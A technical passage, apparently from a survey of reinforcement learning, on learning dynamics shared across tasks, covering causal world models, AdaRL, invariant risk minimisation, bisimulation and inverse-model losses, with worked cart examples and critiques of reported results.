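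The laboratory can divide this allowance equally between pushes and drag. The effect of a full push may then differ by up to 0.005, and the drag factor by up to 0.0025 because it multiplies speeds of up to 2. With 100 pushes per cart, the 90% interval for the difference in the push effect is about ±0.012 even if the estimates agree exactly. This is wider than the allowed ±0.005, so the result is inconclusive: the data do not establish equivalence, even though they give no reason to reject equality.

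For the test to have a good chance of passing carts that really are equal, the tolerance should be about three standard errors of the difference. Reaching that precision takes about 1,800 random full pushes per cart for the push effect. For the drag factor it takes about 56,000, because random pushes leave the velocity close to zero. Starting many short episodes at different speeds, so that the velocity has a standard deviation of 1, reduces this to about 7,200. Both coefficients have to pass, but no Bonferroni correction is necessary, since the carts can be falsely declared equal only if the test passes a coefficient that really is out of tolerance.

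For nonlinear models, the same reasoning requires an upper confidence bound on the difference at every state and action that the agent may visit. Confidence bounds like those of Massiani and colleagues could provide one, but they require a smoothness assumption and a great deal of data.

Data from tasks that fail the equivalence test may still be worth pooling. *Data-pooling Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Healthcare Intervention* (2022) combines data from a target group with several historical data sets, given a bound on how much each one differs from the target. Weighting the data sets by these bounds gives narrower confidence intervals than merging them all and using their average difference.

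## Splitting the dynamics into shared and task-specific parts

With random pushes, the light and heavy carts differed in their response to a push, but the data showed no difference in drag. A laboratory that fits a separate model to each cart makes no use of what they have in common. If it pools the data, it gets a push effect of about 0.075, which is wrong for both carts. It needs a model with one part that all tasks share and another that each task can change. This section assumes that the state variables are known. The remaining questions are how to combine the two parts and how to find out which mechanisms belong to each.

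### Adding or multiplying a correction

The simplest combination is a sum:

Tᵢ(s'|s,a) = T₀(s'|s,a) + Dᵢ(s'|s,a).

The transition function of task i is Tᵢ = T₀ + Dᵢ, where T₀ is shared across tasks and Dᵢ is specific to task i. For each state and action, the entries of Dᵢ add up to zero because those of Tᵢ and T₀ both add up to 1. In a composite MDP, T₀ has low rank (a few features of the state and action determine it) and Dᵢ is sparse (it is zero almost everywhere).

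A sparse difference suits local changes. Suppose a robot moves between ten rooms in four directions and every move succeeds. T then has 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 entries. Locking one door changes four of them. On each side of the door, the probability of reaching the next room falls from 1 to 0 and the probability of staying put rises from 0 to 1. A robot that knows T₀ has only these four numbers to learn, though it does not know in advance which four. A change of mass is not local, because it alters the outcome of every push at every velocity.

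For continuous states, one can split the expected next state in the same way, as fᵢ(s,a) = f(s,a) + gᵢ(s,a). The split is arbitrary unless something keeps the corrections gᵢ small, since one could subtract any function from f and add it to every gᵢ without changing the predictions. If the laboratory minimises the squared size of the corrections for its two carts, f gets a push effect of 0.075 and the corrections are +0.025 and −0.025. The corrections to position and drag are zero, so the fit identifies these as parts of the dynamics that the carts share. But for a third cart of mass 3, f predicts a push effect of 0.075, while the true effect is 0.033. The model doesn't relate the corrections to each other, so those for masses 1 and 2 give no information about mass 3, just as with the lookup table with one entry per task.

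Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Efficient Causal Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Systematic Generalization*, use a product instead:

Pᵢ(s'|s,a) = P_G(s'|s,a) · Fᵢ(s'|s,a).

Here G is a graph containing only the influences that are present in every environment of a possibly infinite family. P_G is a factored transition model built on this graph, and Fᵢ contains whatever is specific to environment i. The aim is for the agent to sample a finite number of environments, without rewards, and then be able to plan for any reward in any environment of the family, including ones it has never entered.

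The product alone assumes nothing, because Fᵢ can make up for any choice of P_G. The content lies in three further assumptions:

- λ-sufficiency: for every state and action, the L1 distance between P_G and Pᵢ is at most λ in every environment.
- Diversity: the influences common to the training environments are exactly those common to the whole family.
- Evenness: the factors Fᵢ average to 1 over the training environments, so pooling their data gives P_G.

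Mutti and colleagues use the example of people whose weight and academic performance depend on sleep, study, diet, exercise and caffeine. Caffeine affects the weight of only some people. If it affected the weight of everyone in the training set, the diversity condition would fail, and the algorithm would treat the link between caffeine and weight as universal.

The algorithm needs a simulator that the agent can set to any state before sampling a transition. In each training environment, it draws states and actions uniformly and tests every current variable against every next variable for independence. It keeps the links found in all the environments, estimates P_G by counting transitions in a mixture of those environments, and gives the result to a planner. The links need no further test of direction because influences run only from one time step to the next. However, the pairwise tests can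 miss variables that have an effect only in combination. Suppose the cart has a switch that reverses its motor. If the push and the switch are both random, neither is related to the next velocity on its own, although together they determine how the velocity changes, so the tests would miss both links.

However much training data the agent has, part of the error remains, because P_G leaves out what is special about the new environment. With S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound on this part of the loss is

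2λSAH³.

For S = 10, A = 4, H = 10 and λ = 0.01, the bound equals 2 × 0.01 × 10 × 4 × 1,000 = 800. The largest possible return is 10, so the bound provides no useful guarantee. λ would have to be 0.0000125 for the bound to fall to 1.

Mutti and colleagues are right that only samples from the new environment can remove this error, but the error looks large mostly because their proof gives a loose bound. The simulation lemma for a fixed number of steps gives a much smaller one. At each step, a model within λ of the truth assigns at most λ/2 of the probability to the wrong next states, and the reward still to come after step h is at most H − h. The error in a policy's value is therefore at most 0.005 × (9 + 8 + … + 0) = 0.225, and an agent that plans in the model loses at most twice that, or 0.45 out of 10. The factor SA enters their proof because they compare the states a policy visits with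 uniform sampling, which is unnecessary here because λ already bounds the model's error at every state and action.

The amount of data is also a theoretical figure. It grows with H⁶S⁴A², which is 160 billion in this example before other factors are included. Exploring each environment separately takes an amount that grows with H³S²A. Ignoring constants, the shared model saves data only if the family has more than about 400,000 environments for each one used in training. Unlike separate exploration, it can also serve an infinite family.

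In a small synthetic test with three training environments, the algorithm recovered the common graph exactly given enough samples. The distance between the estimated and true P_G levelled off at about 0.05 instead of zero, because the environments were not perfectly even. For an unseen environment, the estimated optimal value was close to the true one.

This approach would work badly for the two carts. Under a full push, the pooled data are an equal mixture of two Gaussians whose means differ by 0.05. If the noise also has standard deviation 0.05, the L1 distance from the mixture to either cart's own distribution is 0.38, so λ must be at least that large. A shared model with an unknown correction is useful when environments differ slightly or in only a few places, but a difference in mass has a large effect on the dynamics in many places.

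### Change factors and masks

A few numbers can describe a large change if they enter the shared function as inputs. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *AdaRL*, write the mechanism of each state variable as

sᵢ' = fᵢ(cᵢ ⊙ s, dᵢ · a, eᵢ ⊙ θₖ, noise).

The change factors θₖ are the task parameters of task k. The masks cᵢ, dᵢ and eᵢ consist of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so a zero in a mask removes the corresponding input. Tasks share the functions and masks and differ only in θₖ. The rewards and observations have similar equations with their own change factors.

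For the cart, let the state be (x, v) and let θ = 1/m. The equation for x' has the state mask (1, 1), and its masks for the action and θ are both 0. The equation for v' has the state mask (0, 1), and its other two masks are 1. This leaves

x' = x + 0.1v and v' = 0.95v + 0.1aθ + noise.

The masks specify in advance that a new mass can affect only the second equation. Hidden-parameter models with an undivided context lack this information, so a change in the context could alter any part of the dynamics.

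The mask must contain a 1 for an influence even if it exists in only one task. Suppose one track has a magnet at its far end, so the cart's position affects its acceleration on that track. The mask for v' must then include x in all tasks, and a second change factor is set to zero on the other tracks to remove the influence there.

Huang and colleagues learn the functions, masks and change factors together from all the training tasks. To the prediction loss they add penalties on the total size of the masks, with a separate weight for each kind of link (from state to state, from action to state, from θ to state, and so on), and a penalty on differences between tasks:

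w · Σ |θⱼ − θₖ|, summing over pairs of tasks.

The mask penalties remove links that hardly improve prediction. The penalty on differences encodes the assumption that only a few factors change, since a factor will vary between tasks only if this improves prediction enough to outweigh the added penalty. It doesn't fully enforce that assumption, because training can shrink θ tenfold while a flexible function multiplies it by ten internally, which reduces the penalty without changing the model's predictions. The penalty weights also need tuning, because weights that are too large remove influences that matter only rarely, and weights that are too small leave spurious ones.

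In a new task, the agent collects a few samples, estimates θ and leaves everything else fixed. Its policy takes θ as an input, so it needs no further training.

The policy needs only some of the variables, and *AdaRL* selects them by working backwards from the reward. It keeps a state variable if that variable affects the reward or the next value of a variable already kept. It keeps a change factor if that factor affects the reward or how a kept variable changes. For the cart that earns a reward near a certain place, the rule selects x and v, as linear MISA did, and adds 1/m because 1/m affects v'. If the reward depends only on speed, the rule omits x. The rule also omits any factor that changes only the observations, such as the colour of the lamp, though the agent may need that factor to infer the state.

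Linear MISA requires the mechanisms of the reward's ancestors to stay the same in every task, whereas Huang and colleagues let them change and give the policy information about how they differ between tasks. They prove that the selected variables are sufficient and minimal, but minimal only with respect to the graph, so the set can include variables that the best policy doesn't need. In "go right", for example, the rule keeps v and 1/m because both affect the reward, but the best action is a full push to the right whatever their values.

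### What the data can identify

Huang and colleagues also prove that the masks are identifiable when the agent sees the state. Their proof pools the data from all tasks and substitutes the task label k for the unknown change factors. Two variables have no direct link if they are independent given k and some set of the other variables. The remaining links run from earlier variables to later ones. A variable's mechanism changes between tasks if the variable remains dependent on k given every set of the other variables. For the carts, k doesn't help predict x' once x and v are known, but it does help predict v' from v and a.

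The theorem assumes faithfulness, which means that the data contain no independences apart from those the graph implies. A controller that always applies a = −0.5z violates this. Once z is known the action adds nothing, and once the action is known z adds nothing, so the tests would delete both links even though both influences are real. (Huang and colleagues train on data from random policies, which avoids the problem.)

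The result covers which links exist and which mechanisms change, but not the functions or the values of θ. Because the tests use only the task label, they cannot show whether two changed mechanisms respond to one underlying factor or to two. A remark at the end of the proof adds that, without an extra assumption, the tests are guaranteed to find some of the changed mechanisms but may miss others. The theorem does not cover hidden states, but Huang and colleagues show that similar tests on observations, actions and rewards can still locate the changes in some cases. For example, they conclude that only the reward function has changed if the observations are independent of the task label but the action and the label are dependent given the reward.

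A separate theorem bounds the error in estimated values on new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, one of its terms is

√( (KL + ln(2n/δ)) / (2(n−1)) ),

where n is the number of training tasks, 1 − δ is the confidence level, and KL measures how far training has moved the distribution over change factors from its starting point. Even if KL is zero, five tasks at 95% confidence give 0.81, which is close to no guarantee. Getting this term down to 0.1 would take about 500 tasks.

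### Cartpole with unfamiliar gravity

Huang and colleagues tested their method on a modified Cartpole with five training values of gravity from 5 to 40. They recorded 10,000 random trials of 40 steps at each value. The table gives the means and standard deviations of the scores over 30 random seeds. These tests used a gravity of 55, which is outside the training range, and the true state as input.

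| Method | 20 target samples | 50 target samples | 10,000 target samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaRL | 396 ± 102 | 508 ± 138 | 605 ± 118 |
| AdaRL without masks | 292 ± 92 | 440 ± 158 | 495 ± 151 |
| PEARL | 362 ± 57 | 435 ± 102 | 586 ± 99 |
| CAVIA | 356 ± 77 | 392 ± 126 | 503 ± 133 |
| Pooled training | 244 ± 45 | 205 ± 40 | 349 ± 72 |

PEARL and CAVIA are meta-learning methods that adapt a single context to each new task. An oracle trained entirely in the target task scored 694 ± 101. With 50 samples, AdaRL closed about 60% of the gap between pooled training and the oracle. It scored 508 against 440 for the version without masks, a difference of about half the spread between seeds. With 30 seeds per method, its leads over that version and over PEARL are both statistically significant at the 5% level, but comparing single runs could easily have reversed the order.

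With 10,000 samples, AdaRL still scored 89 points below the oracle, so errors in estimating θ from few samples do not explain the whole gap. Training included no gravity above 40, so the model and policy both had to extrapolate.

Huang and colleagues describe the pooled training baseline as a fixed model learned from the training tasks, so the number of target samples should not affect its results. Its mean still varied from 205 to 349, far more than the spread between seeds would suggest. Whatever caused that variation could also have affected comparisons between methods that differ by 70 points. The test also uses only one gravity outside the training range, and running more seeds would not show how the method performs at other values.

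At a gravity of 15, inside the training range, AdaRL scored 2,218 with masks and 1,941 without them, a difference that was not significant. When both gravity and the cart's mass were outside the range, it scored 689, compared with 939 for an oracle. The learned change factors also made physical sense, at least in the version of the game with images. They were nearly linear in gravity and nonlinear but monotonic in mass, which fits how mass enters the dynamics.

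The method assumes θ stays constant within a task. *Factored Adaptation for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2022) extends the factored approach to environments that change over time.

### Testing each possible influence

Tests can replace the mask penalties, and with them the need to balance sparsity against accuracy. In Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, a link from variable i to the next value of variable j requires just one test: does sᵢ still help to predict sⱼ' when the action and all the other state variables are known? The measure is the conditional mutual information,

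E[ log p(sⱼ'|s,a) − log p(sⱼ'|s without sᵢ, a) ],

which is the average gain in log-probability from including sᵢ. The method keeps the link if the gain exceeds a threshold. A similar test, which leaves out the action instead, decides whether the action affects sⱼ'.

One test is enough because fixing all the other current variables blocks every indirect route from sᵢ to sⱼ'. This requires the state to be fully observable and variables not to influence one another within a time step. The state also must not contain redundant variables, such as a robot arm's joint angles together with the position of its hand. If it contained both a velocity and an exact speedometer reading, neither would add information once the other was known, so the test could drop both.

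Training a separate predictor for every omitted variable would take a lot of computation, so Wang and colleagues use one network for each sⱼ'. It turns each input into a vector of features and takes the largest value in each position across the vectors. Setting one input's features to minus infinity removes that input, so the same network can predict with or without a given variable.

The size of the gain depends on the data as well as the mechanism. Suppose the cart's pushes are Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5 and the transition noise has standard deviation 0.05. The push then has a gain of ½ ln 2 = 0.35 on the light cart and 0.11 on the heavy one. If the standard deviation of the pushes is 0.1 instead, the gains fall to 0.0196 and 0.005. A threshold of 0.02 would then remove the push from both equations even though the carts have not changed.

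To obtain informative data, the method rewards its exploring agent for transitions that the full model predicts better than the current sparse one, since these suggest a missing link. In a simulated robot task, the resulting graph was 90.2% accurate, which means about 54 errors among 552 possible links. Choosing uniformly at random among the same skills gave 89.1%, and a method that used a sparsity penalty gave 84.4%. In simpler simulations, where an action recolours an object and the change spreads to others, the tests recovered between 99% and 100% of the links correctly. All figures are averages over three seeds.

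The sparse models kept their accuracy on unseen states, while the accuracy of models that use every variable fell by 60 to 90% in some environments. In one of the recolouring simulations, the causal model was 97.3% accurate on both familiar and unseen states. The accuracy of a competing model that lets each variable depend on only one other fell from 88.0% on familiar states to 35.7% on unseen ones.

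Wang and colleagues gave "unseen" values only to object positions that do not affect colour, and to markers on the table that do not affect the robot, then measured predictions of the other variables. In the cart example, this is like changing the colour of the lamp. Like the linear MISA one, this experiment shows that removing a spurious variable protects the model from changes in that variable, but it does not test predictions at speeds the cart has never reached.

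The learned graph also yields a state abstraction that does not depend on any reward. It keeps the variables that the action can influence, directly or through others, and the uncontrollable variables that affect those, and drops the rest. For a robot, it would keep a door the robot can open and an obstacle that might block the door, but not a clock on the wall. With this abstraction, agents learned to lift and stack blocks from less data than agents using the full state.

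In some environments the correct dependency graph is dense, so there is little to remove. In a grid world where heavier objects push lighter ones, for example, a light object against the wall can block a heavy one, so each object's motion can depend on all the others. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no advantage there. A single graph for all states also cannot represent that a block depends on the gripper only while they touch.

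Causal Dynamics Learning works within one environment, so its graph does not show which mechanisms would change in a new task. Pooling data from the tasks and testing the task label as an additional input to each mechanism could identify them. The identifiability proof in *AdaRL* is based on this idea.

### Choosing variables for each reward

When the task is to move one block out of many, keeping everything the agent can control is wasteful. It is also sometimes a serious mistake to drop everything the agent cannot control. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car. The car cannot change a traffic light, and the light does not physically move the car, so the earlier method discards the light and the car cannot obey the traffic rules.

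Their correction, Causal Bisimulation Modeling, applies the same test to find the variables that affect the reward, then adds all the ancestors of those variables in the dynamics graph. This is the backward rule of *AdaRL* without change factors. All tasks in the environment share one dynamics model, so a new task needs only a new reward model.

The other correction changes how the model makes predictions. A block stays still until the gripper touches it. With limited data, a network that outputs the next position directly tends to smooth over this abrupt change, which can produce false links in the graph. Wang and colleagues instead train a network to score candidate next values, and choose the one with the highest score. In a simulation with blocks, this raised the accuracy of the graph from 87.5% to 90.5%. When the method was given the true variables behind the reward, the accuracy of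 its abstraction for picking up a block rose from 53% to 96%. A small improvement in the graph can raise the abstraction's accuracy this much because one false link into an ancestor of the reward adds another variable and all of its ancestors.

In tests on picking and stacking, Wang and colleagues replaced every irrelevant variable with noise. Only their method and an oracle given the correct variables performed about as well as before. The earlier abstraction failed because it still included blocks the task did not involve.

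The scoring model is slower than direct prediction. With 8,192 candidate values per variable, it took 163 seconds to predict 25,000 transitions, while direct prediction took 6 seconds. With 2,048 candidates, it took 48 seconds and was almost as accurate. The scoring model also tends to miss links that are necessary but rarely active, whereas direct prediction tends to add spurious ones.

### Should an agent keep only what is invariant?

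Huang and colleagues object to methods that look for an invariant part and discard the rest, partly because the common part may shrink as the number of tasks grows, which defeats the purpose of collecting more tasks. By construction, the graph G in the work of Mutti and colleagues can lose links but never gain them as environments are added. The two carts share their drag and the mechanism for position. Adding a cart on ice leaves only the position mechanism in common, and adding a cart with slipping wheels could remove that too if x' depended on the slip.

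This is consistent with invariant causal prediction, where more environments can only enlarge the set of causes found, because those environments keep the mechanism fixed. Changing the starting speed or the lamp then makes the mechanism easier to find. When tasks change the mechanism itself, they share less of it, so there is less to find.

Their other reason is that the discarded part is useful. They cite research on domain adaptation in which the varying part of the data improved predictions. In the cart example, ignoring this part can make an agent miss its target speed. Suppose the task is to hold a speed of 0.5 with a constant push. The light cart needs a push of 0.25 and the heavy one 0.5. An agent that knows only the average push effect of 0.075 applies 0.33, which takes the light cart to a speed of 0.67 and the heavy cart to 0.33. An agent that measured the cart's speed and corrected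 the push could do better, but only by using information about the particular cart.

Mutti and colleagues can reply that their agent must act in the new environment before collecting any data there, so it cannot estimate a change factor. The shared model is then the best it can use, and it has to accept the remaining error. This defence is much weaker if the agent can collect even a few samples, such as the 25 full pushes that give a usable estimate of 1/m.

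The case for discarding spurious variables is stronger, because a variable like the lamp's colour can only mislead a model of the cart's motion. Mass, however, affects the motion by the same rule in every task, so removing it from the inputs makes an invariant mechanism appear to change between tasks.

The common part therefore doesn't have to shrink, as long as the model gains an input for each new kind of variation. Each input is another quantity to estimate in the target task, and it has to vary enough across the training tasks for the model to learn its effect. If it doesn't, as with gravity above 40 in the Cartpole experiment, the shared function may use the change factor incorrectly even when its value is known.

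## Learning the shared dynamics from images

When the inputs are images instead of state variables, the learner has to train an encoder and a latent transition model together, usually by minimising the squared error in predicting the next latent state (the forward loss). In a regression on measured velocities, the target v' is fixed. Here the encoder also produces the target, so training can reduce the error by making the target easier to predict. In the extreme case, the encoder maps every image to the same point, a failure known as representation collapse.

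Many world models therefore add a term that keeps the latent states spread out. SIGReg, a common choice, pushes their distribution towards a standard Gaussian. This rules out the constant encoder but still allows others that are just as useless. Suppose the lamp's brightness varies between episodes but stays constant within each. A one-dimensional encoder could then record only the brightness, rescaled to look Gaussian. Its next output would be perfectly predictable from its current one but would contain no information about the cart.

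An encoder can also lose part of the machine itself. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove this for linear systems with an unstable part, such as a balanced pole, whose errors grow unless a controller corrects them. If the stable part evolves independently of the unstable part, an encoder can keep only the stable part. Its one-step error is zero and its output can be exactly Gaussian, but no controller that relies on it can stabilise the system. (The identifiability theorem for controlled world models does not rule this out, because it assumes a latent state with as many coordinates as the true one, and here there are fewer.)

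### Nonlinear MISA

Zhang and colleagues proposed an early answer in 2020, a neural-network counterpart to linear MISA for tasks that share their latent dynamics but look different. It has two encoders. The shared encoder φ is meant to hold the state, and a task-specific encoder ψₑ is meant to hold the background of task e. Each has its own dynamics model, fₛ for the shared part and fₑ for the task-specific part, and a decoder combines their predictions into the next image. The loss for the shared parts, added up over the training tasks, is

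‖decoder(fₛ(φ(o),a), fₑ(ψₑ(o),a)) − o'‖² + α_R · (R(φ(o),a,φ(o')) − r)² − α_C · H(C(φ(o))).

The first term is the error in reconstructing the next image. It prevents total collapse, since a decoder cannot reconstruct a moving cart from two constants. The second is the error of a shared reward model R. In the third, H is the entropy of the output of a classifier C that predicts the task from φ(o). This entropy is highest when C gives every task the same probability. Training alternates between improving C and changing φ to raise the entropy, so that φ(o) loses the information that distinguishes the tasks. The weights α_R and α_C need tuning.

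The reconstruction term does not determine which encoder stores the cart's state. The task-specific model also receives the action, so ψₑ and fₑ could predict the whole image alone. Only the reward term requires φ to contain any information, and it covers only the immediate reward. If that reward depends on the cart being near a certain place, φ could encode the position while ψₑ encodes the velocity. Linear MISA avoids this by searching for the causes of every variable it selects. The nonlinear loss has no equivalent, and none of its terms compares fₛ(φ(o),a) with φ(o').

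In early experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained Nonlinear MISA on Cheetah Run, a simulated running robot, with two background colours and tested it on two others. It predicted better than the same method trained on one colour, and better than a single model trained on the pooled data. When the tasks differed in camera angle and the model had to imitate an expert's actions, its test error still grew during training, but more slowly than the alternatives' error did.

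The Cartpole experiment used state variables and added an extra one that was a multiple of a real variable. The factor was 1 and 2 in the two training tasks and 3 in the test. Noise on the real variable made a learner more likely to rely on the extra one. The gap between training and test performance was much smaller for nonlinear MISA than for an agent trained on the pooled data. Each result comes from 10 seeds, but from only two training tasks and one simple kind of variation. The comparisons are between whole methods, so they don't show how much the classifier or any other term contributed.

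### When the classifier removes part of the state

The classifier cannot distinguish a difference in background from a difference in the states the agent visits. Suppose the agent in daylight always pushes right and the agent under the lamp always pushes left. The carts are identical, but their velocities settle around +2 and −2, so the sign of the velocity identifies the task as reliably as the lighting does. To prevent the classifier from identifying the task, φ has to drop the sign. It could keep the speed, whose distribution is the same in both tasks, but the next speed also depends on the direction of motion. From a speed of 1, a full push to the right leads to a speed of 1.05 if the cart was moving right and 0.85 if it was moving left.

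*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) distinguishes features that have the same distribution in every environment from features that predict the target in the same way in every environment. The classifier enforces the first property, but shared dynamics imply only the second. The paper cites evidence that the first property may not be enough for adapting to a new environment.

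The classifier could instead test whether the task label helps to predict the next latent state once the current one and the action are known, as the conditional tests for visible states do. This would keep the velocity in φ, but it would also keep a constant lamp colour, because the next colour equals the current one in every task. The better remedy is for the laboratory to use the same policies and starting states in both tasks. Identical carts then have the same distribution of velocities, so the classifier can tell the tasks apart only by the lighting.

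### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues aimed directly at the second property in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Their method, IRM, looks for features such that a single predictor built on them is the best possible one in every environment. That is a hard optimisation problem, so in practice researchers use a penalty:

Σₑ [ Lₑ(φ) + λ · (dLₑ(wφ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

Here φ is the prediction itself, Lₑ is its loss in environment e, and w is a multiplier. The derivative is zero if rescaling the prediction would not reduce the loss. When predicting the effect of a push on the two carts, the pooled estimate, 0.075a, is penalised in both tasks because the best multiplier is 1.33 for the light cart and 0.67 for the heavy one. For 0.1a/m, the best multiplier is 1 for both carts, so the penalty is zero.

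Zhang and colleagues compared IRM with nonlinear MISA on Cheetah Run. IRM's loss started much higher than MISA's and fell very slowly, and they found IRM "very brittle to tune". Its penalty weight, λ, needs a schedule during training, which adds another possible source of error.

Later theory suggests that IRM has problems beyond tuning. The original paper had no guarantee for nonlinear features, and its guarantee for linear ones required a number of environments that grows with the number of parameters in the representation, although two were often enough in its experiments. Rosenfeld and colleagues give a more precise requirement for a linear classification model with Gaussian features. In that model, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more environments than environmental features, which are features whose relation to the label varies between environments. Otherwise, its predictor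 relies on some of the environmental features. A background with ten such features would require eleven environments.

For nonlinear features, they prove that some predictor nearly minimises the penalised loss and almost matches the ideal predictor in training, yet behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor in environments that are different enough. A low IRM loss therefore does not show that a predictor is invariant, although the proof does not establish that training would find this one.

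IRM can even do worse than ordinary training. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an example in which a digit's shape and colour both predict a label. The shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment. The colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. The test loss is 0.18 for a predictor that uses only shape, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the linear form of IRM, which the penalty approximates. Linear IRM checks one multiplier per environment, and a predictor that relies heavily on colour passes both checks. This happens even with unlimited data. With finite samples, even the truly invariant predictor may fail the condition.

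IRM also does nothing about collapse. If the target is the next latent state, a constant encoder has zero loss and zero penalty.

### Bisimulation

Bisimulation, which merges states with the same rewards and futures, gives another criterion for what an encoder may discard. Learned versions train the encoder so that the distance between two encodings matches the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the distributions of next states. The encoder then discards objects that never affect reward, such as a background fan, even if their motion is perfectly predictable. It keeps a traffic light if ignoring the light reduces reward.

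A bisimulation representation depends on the reward, so it may leave out information that a later task needs. If the training reward is the cart's velocity, for example, the encoder may drop the position. If the reward is zero everywhere, all states are equivalent and a constant encoder is a correct bisimulation. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) object to reward-based methods for this reason in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*. They also point out that learning from rewards takes a lot of data when rewards are rare.

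### Predicting the action

A second network, the inverse model, receives the latent states before and after a step and predicts the action taken between them. Its error also trains the encoder, and this requires no reward. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) explains why this prevents total collapse, in which the encoder maps every image to the same latent state. The inverse model could then do no better than guess the average action, so its error would equal the variance of the actions, which is 1/3 for pushes drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Any lower error requires latent states that carry information about the action.

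Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models*, prove a more specific result about partial collapse. Suppose that actions a₁ and a₂, taken in the same state under the same lighting, lead to visibly different images, but the encoder maps both images to one latent state. The inverse model then gets the same input in both cases and has to give the same answer b. If a₁ has probability p, and ā = pa₁ + (1−p)a₂ is the average action, the expected squared error is

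p(b − a₁)² + (1−p)(b − a₂)² = (b − ā)² + p(1−p)(a₁ − a₂)².

The error is smallest at b = ā, where it equals p(1−p)(a₁ − a₂)². For a cart at rest that is pushed fully right or fully left with equal probability, this is ¼ × 2² = 1. The forward model, however, can predict the merged latent state perfectly for both pushes, so merging the two outcomes does not increase the forward loss on these transitions.

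For any distribution of transitions, the encoder increases the inverse error by the mean squared difference between the expected action given the two images and the expected action given the two latent states. The encoder therefore adds error only when it loses information about the expected action. Any error that arises because the images themselves leave the action ambiguous is the same for every encoder.

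### An experiment with fixed trajectories

Shi and colleagues tested the idea on Push-T, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a goal position. They made two data sets from the same recorded trajectories, so the physical states and actions were identical. One data set used a single appearance and the other used 24, and each rendered every trajectory once. The baseline was a joint-embedding model with a forward loss and SIGReg. Their method, Concat IDM, added an inverse model that receives the two latent states side by side. Both used the same planner, which searches for actions whose predicted final latent state is close to the encoding of a goal image. The table gives average success rates in percent over three training runs, each tested on 500 episodes. "Many" means 24 appearances, except in TwoRoom, where it means 36.

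| Task | One appearance, baseline | One appearance, Concat IDM | Many appearances, baseline | Many appearances, Concat IDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 72.2 | 87.5 | 9.1 | 77.2 |
| TwoRoom | 88.5 | 91.1 | 53.2 | 97.3 |
| Cube | 60.9 | 71.1 | 60.7 | 75.4 |
| Reacher | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On Push-T, the gain from inverse prediction rose from 15 points with one appearance to 68 points with 24. This would be expected if the baseline's encoder mainly encodes appearance, which is easy to predict because it stays constant within a trajectory. However, Shi and colleagues did not directly measure whether the baseline merges the outcomes of different actions. They also held the total amount of physical data fixed, so there were fewer trajectories per appearance with 24 appearances than with one.

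The other tasks limit how general the result is. Reacher, a two-jointed arm, was already at 100%, so it could not improve. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, extra appearances did not hurt the baseline, and the gain grew only from 10 to 15 points.

The ablations on Push-T with 24 appearances are strong evidence that the inverse loss works by changing the encoder. When Shi and colleagues trained the inverse model but blocked its gradients from reaching the encoder, success fell from 75.5% to 21.1%. Shuffling the action labels reduced it to 9.4%, about the level of the baseline. An inverse model that received only the difference between the two latent states averaged 65.8%, but its three runs varied too much to show that it is worse than Concat IDM. On TwoRoom, the two averages were equal. When VICReg, another regulariser, replaced SIGReg, inverse prediction raised success only from 5.2%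 to 26.0%. The weight of the inverse loss was not critical, since a tenth of the default gave 71.0% and ten times the default gave 85.8%, in one run each.

Concat IDM beat the baseline in all nine matched pairs, but the size of the gain is less certain. When Shi and colleagues changed which trajectories had which appearance, Concat IDM's success rate stayed between 74% and 78% in nine runs, while the baseline's ranged from 6% to 61%. The baseline's average success also fell from 24.4% after five passes through the data to 9.1% after ten, so stopping early would have narrowed the gap to about 46 points.

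All these tests used appearances from the training set. With new appearances, the success rate was 13.4% for Concat IDM and 4.2% for the baseline. The encoder had learned to preserve the effects of actions in 24 familiar appearances, and its latent states still contained information about which appearance the agent was seeing. This loss alone is not enough for transfer to new cameras or lighting.

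### Where inverse prediction fails

Lamb and colleagues point out that a one-step inverse model can predict every action correctly even when the encoder merges states that should be kept separate. Imagine a robot in a ring of six rooms, numbered 0 to 5, that can move clockwise, move anticlockwise or stay. Suppose the encoder merges opposite rooms (0 with 3, 1 with 4 and 2 with 5). The three moves still lead to three different latent states, so the inverse model makes no errors, and neither does the forward model. But a robot sent from room 0 to room 3 would be treated as already there, because both rooms have the same latent state.

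Predicting over several steps reveals the merger. A robot that gets from room 1 to room 3 in two steps must have moved clockwise first, while one that gets to room 0 instead cannot have. AC-State, the method of Lamb and colleagues, predicts the first action from two observations up to D steps apart, where D is the largest number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. Among the encoders that predict this action best, it selects the one with the fewest latent states. The method assumes that the controllable part of the environment is deterministic and that the rest evolves independently of it.

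*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) identifies two gaps in the argument that this method always works. To separate two states, the method needs an earlier state from which the agent can reach either of them in exactly the same number of steps. Such a state may not exist, and when it does, the number of steps can exceed D, although 2D² + D steps are always enough (210 for D = 10).

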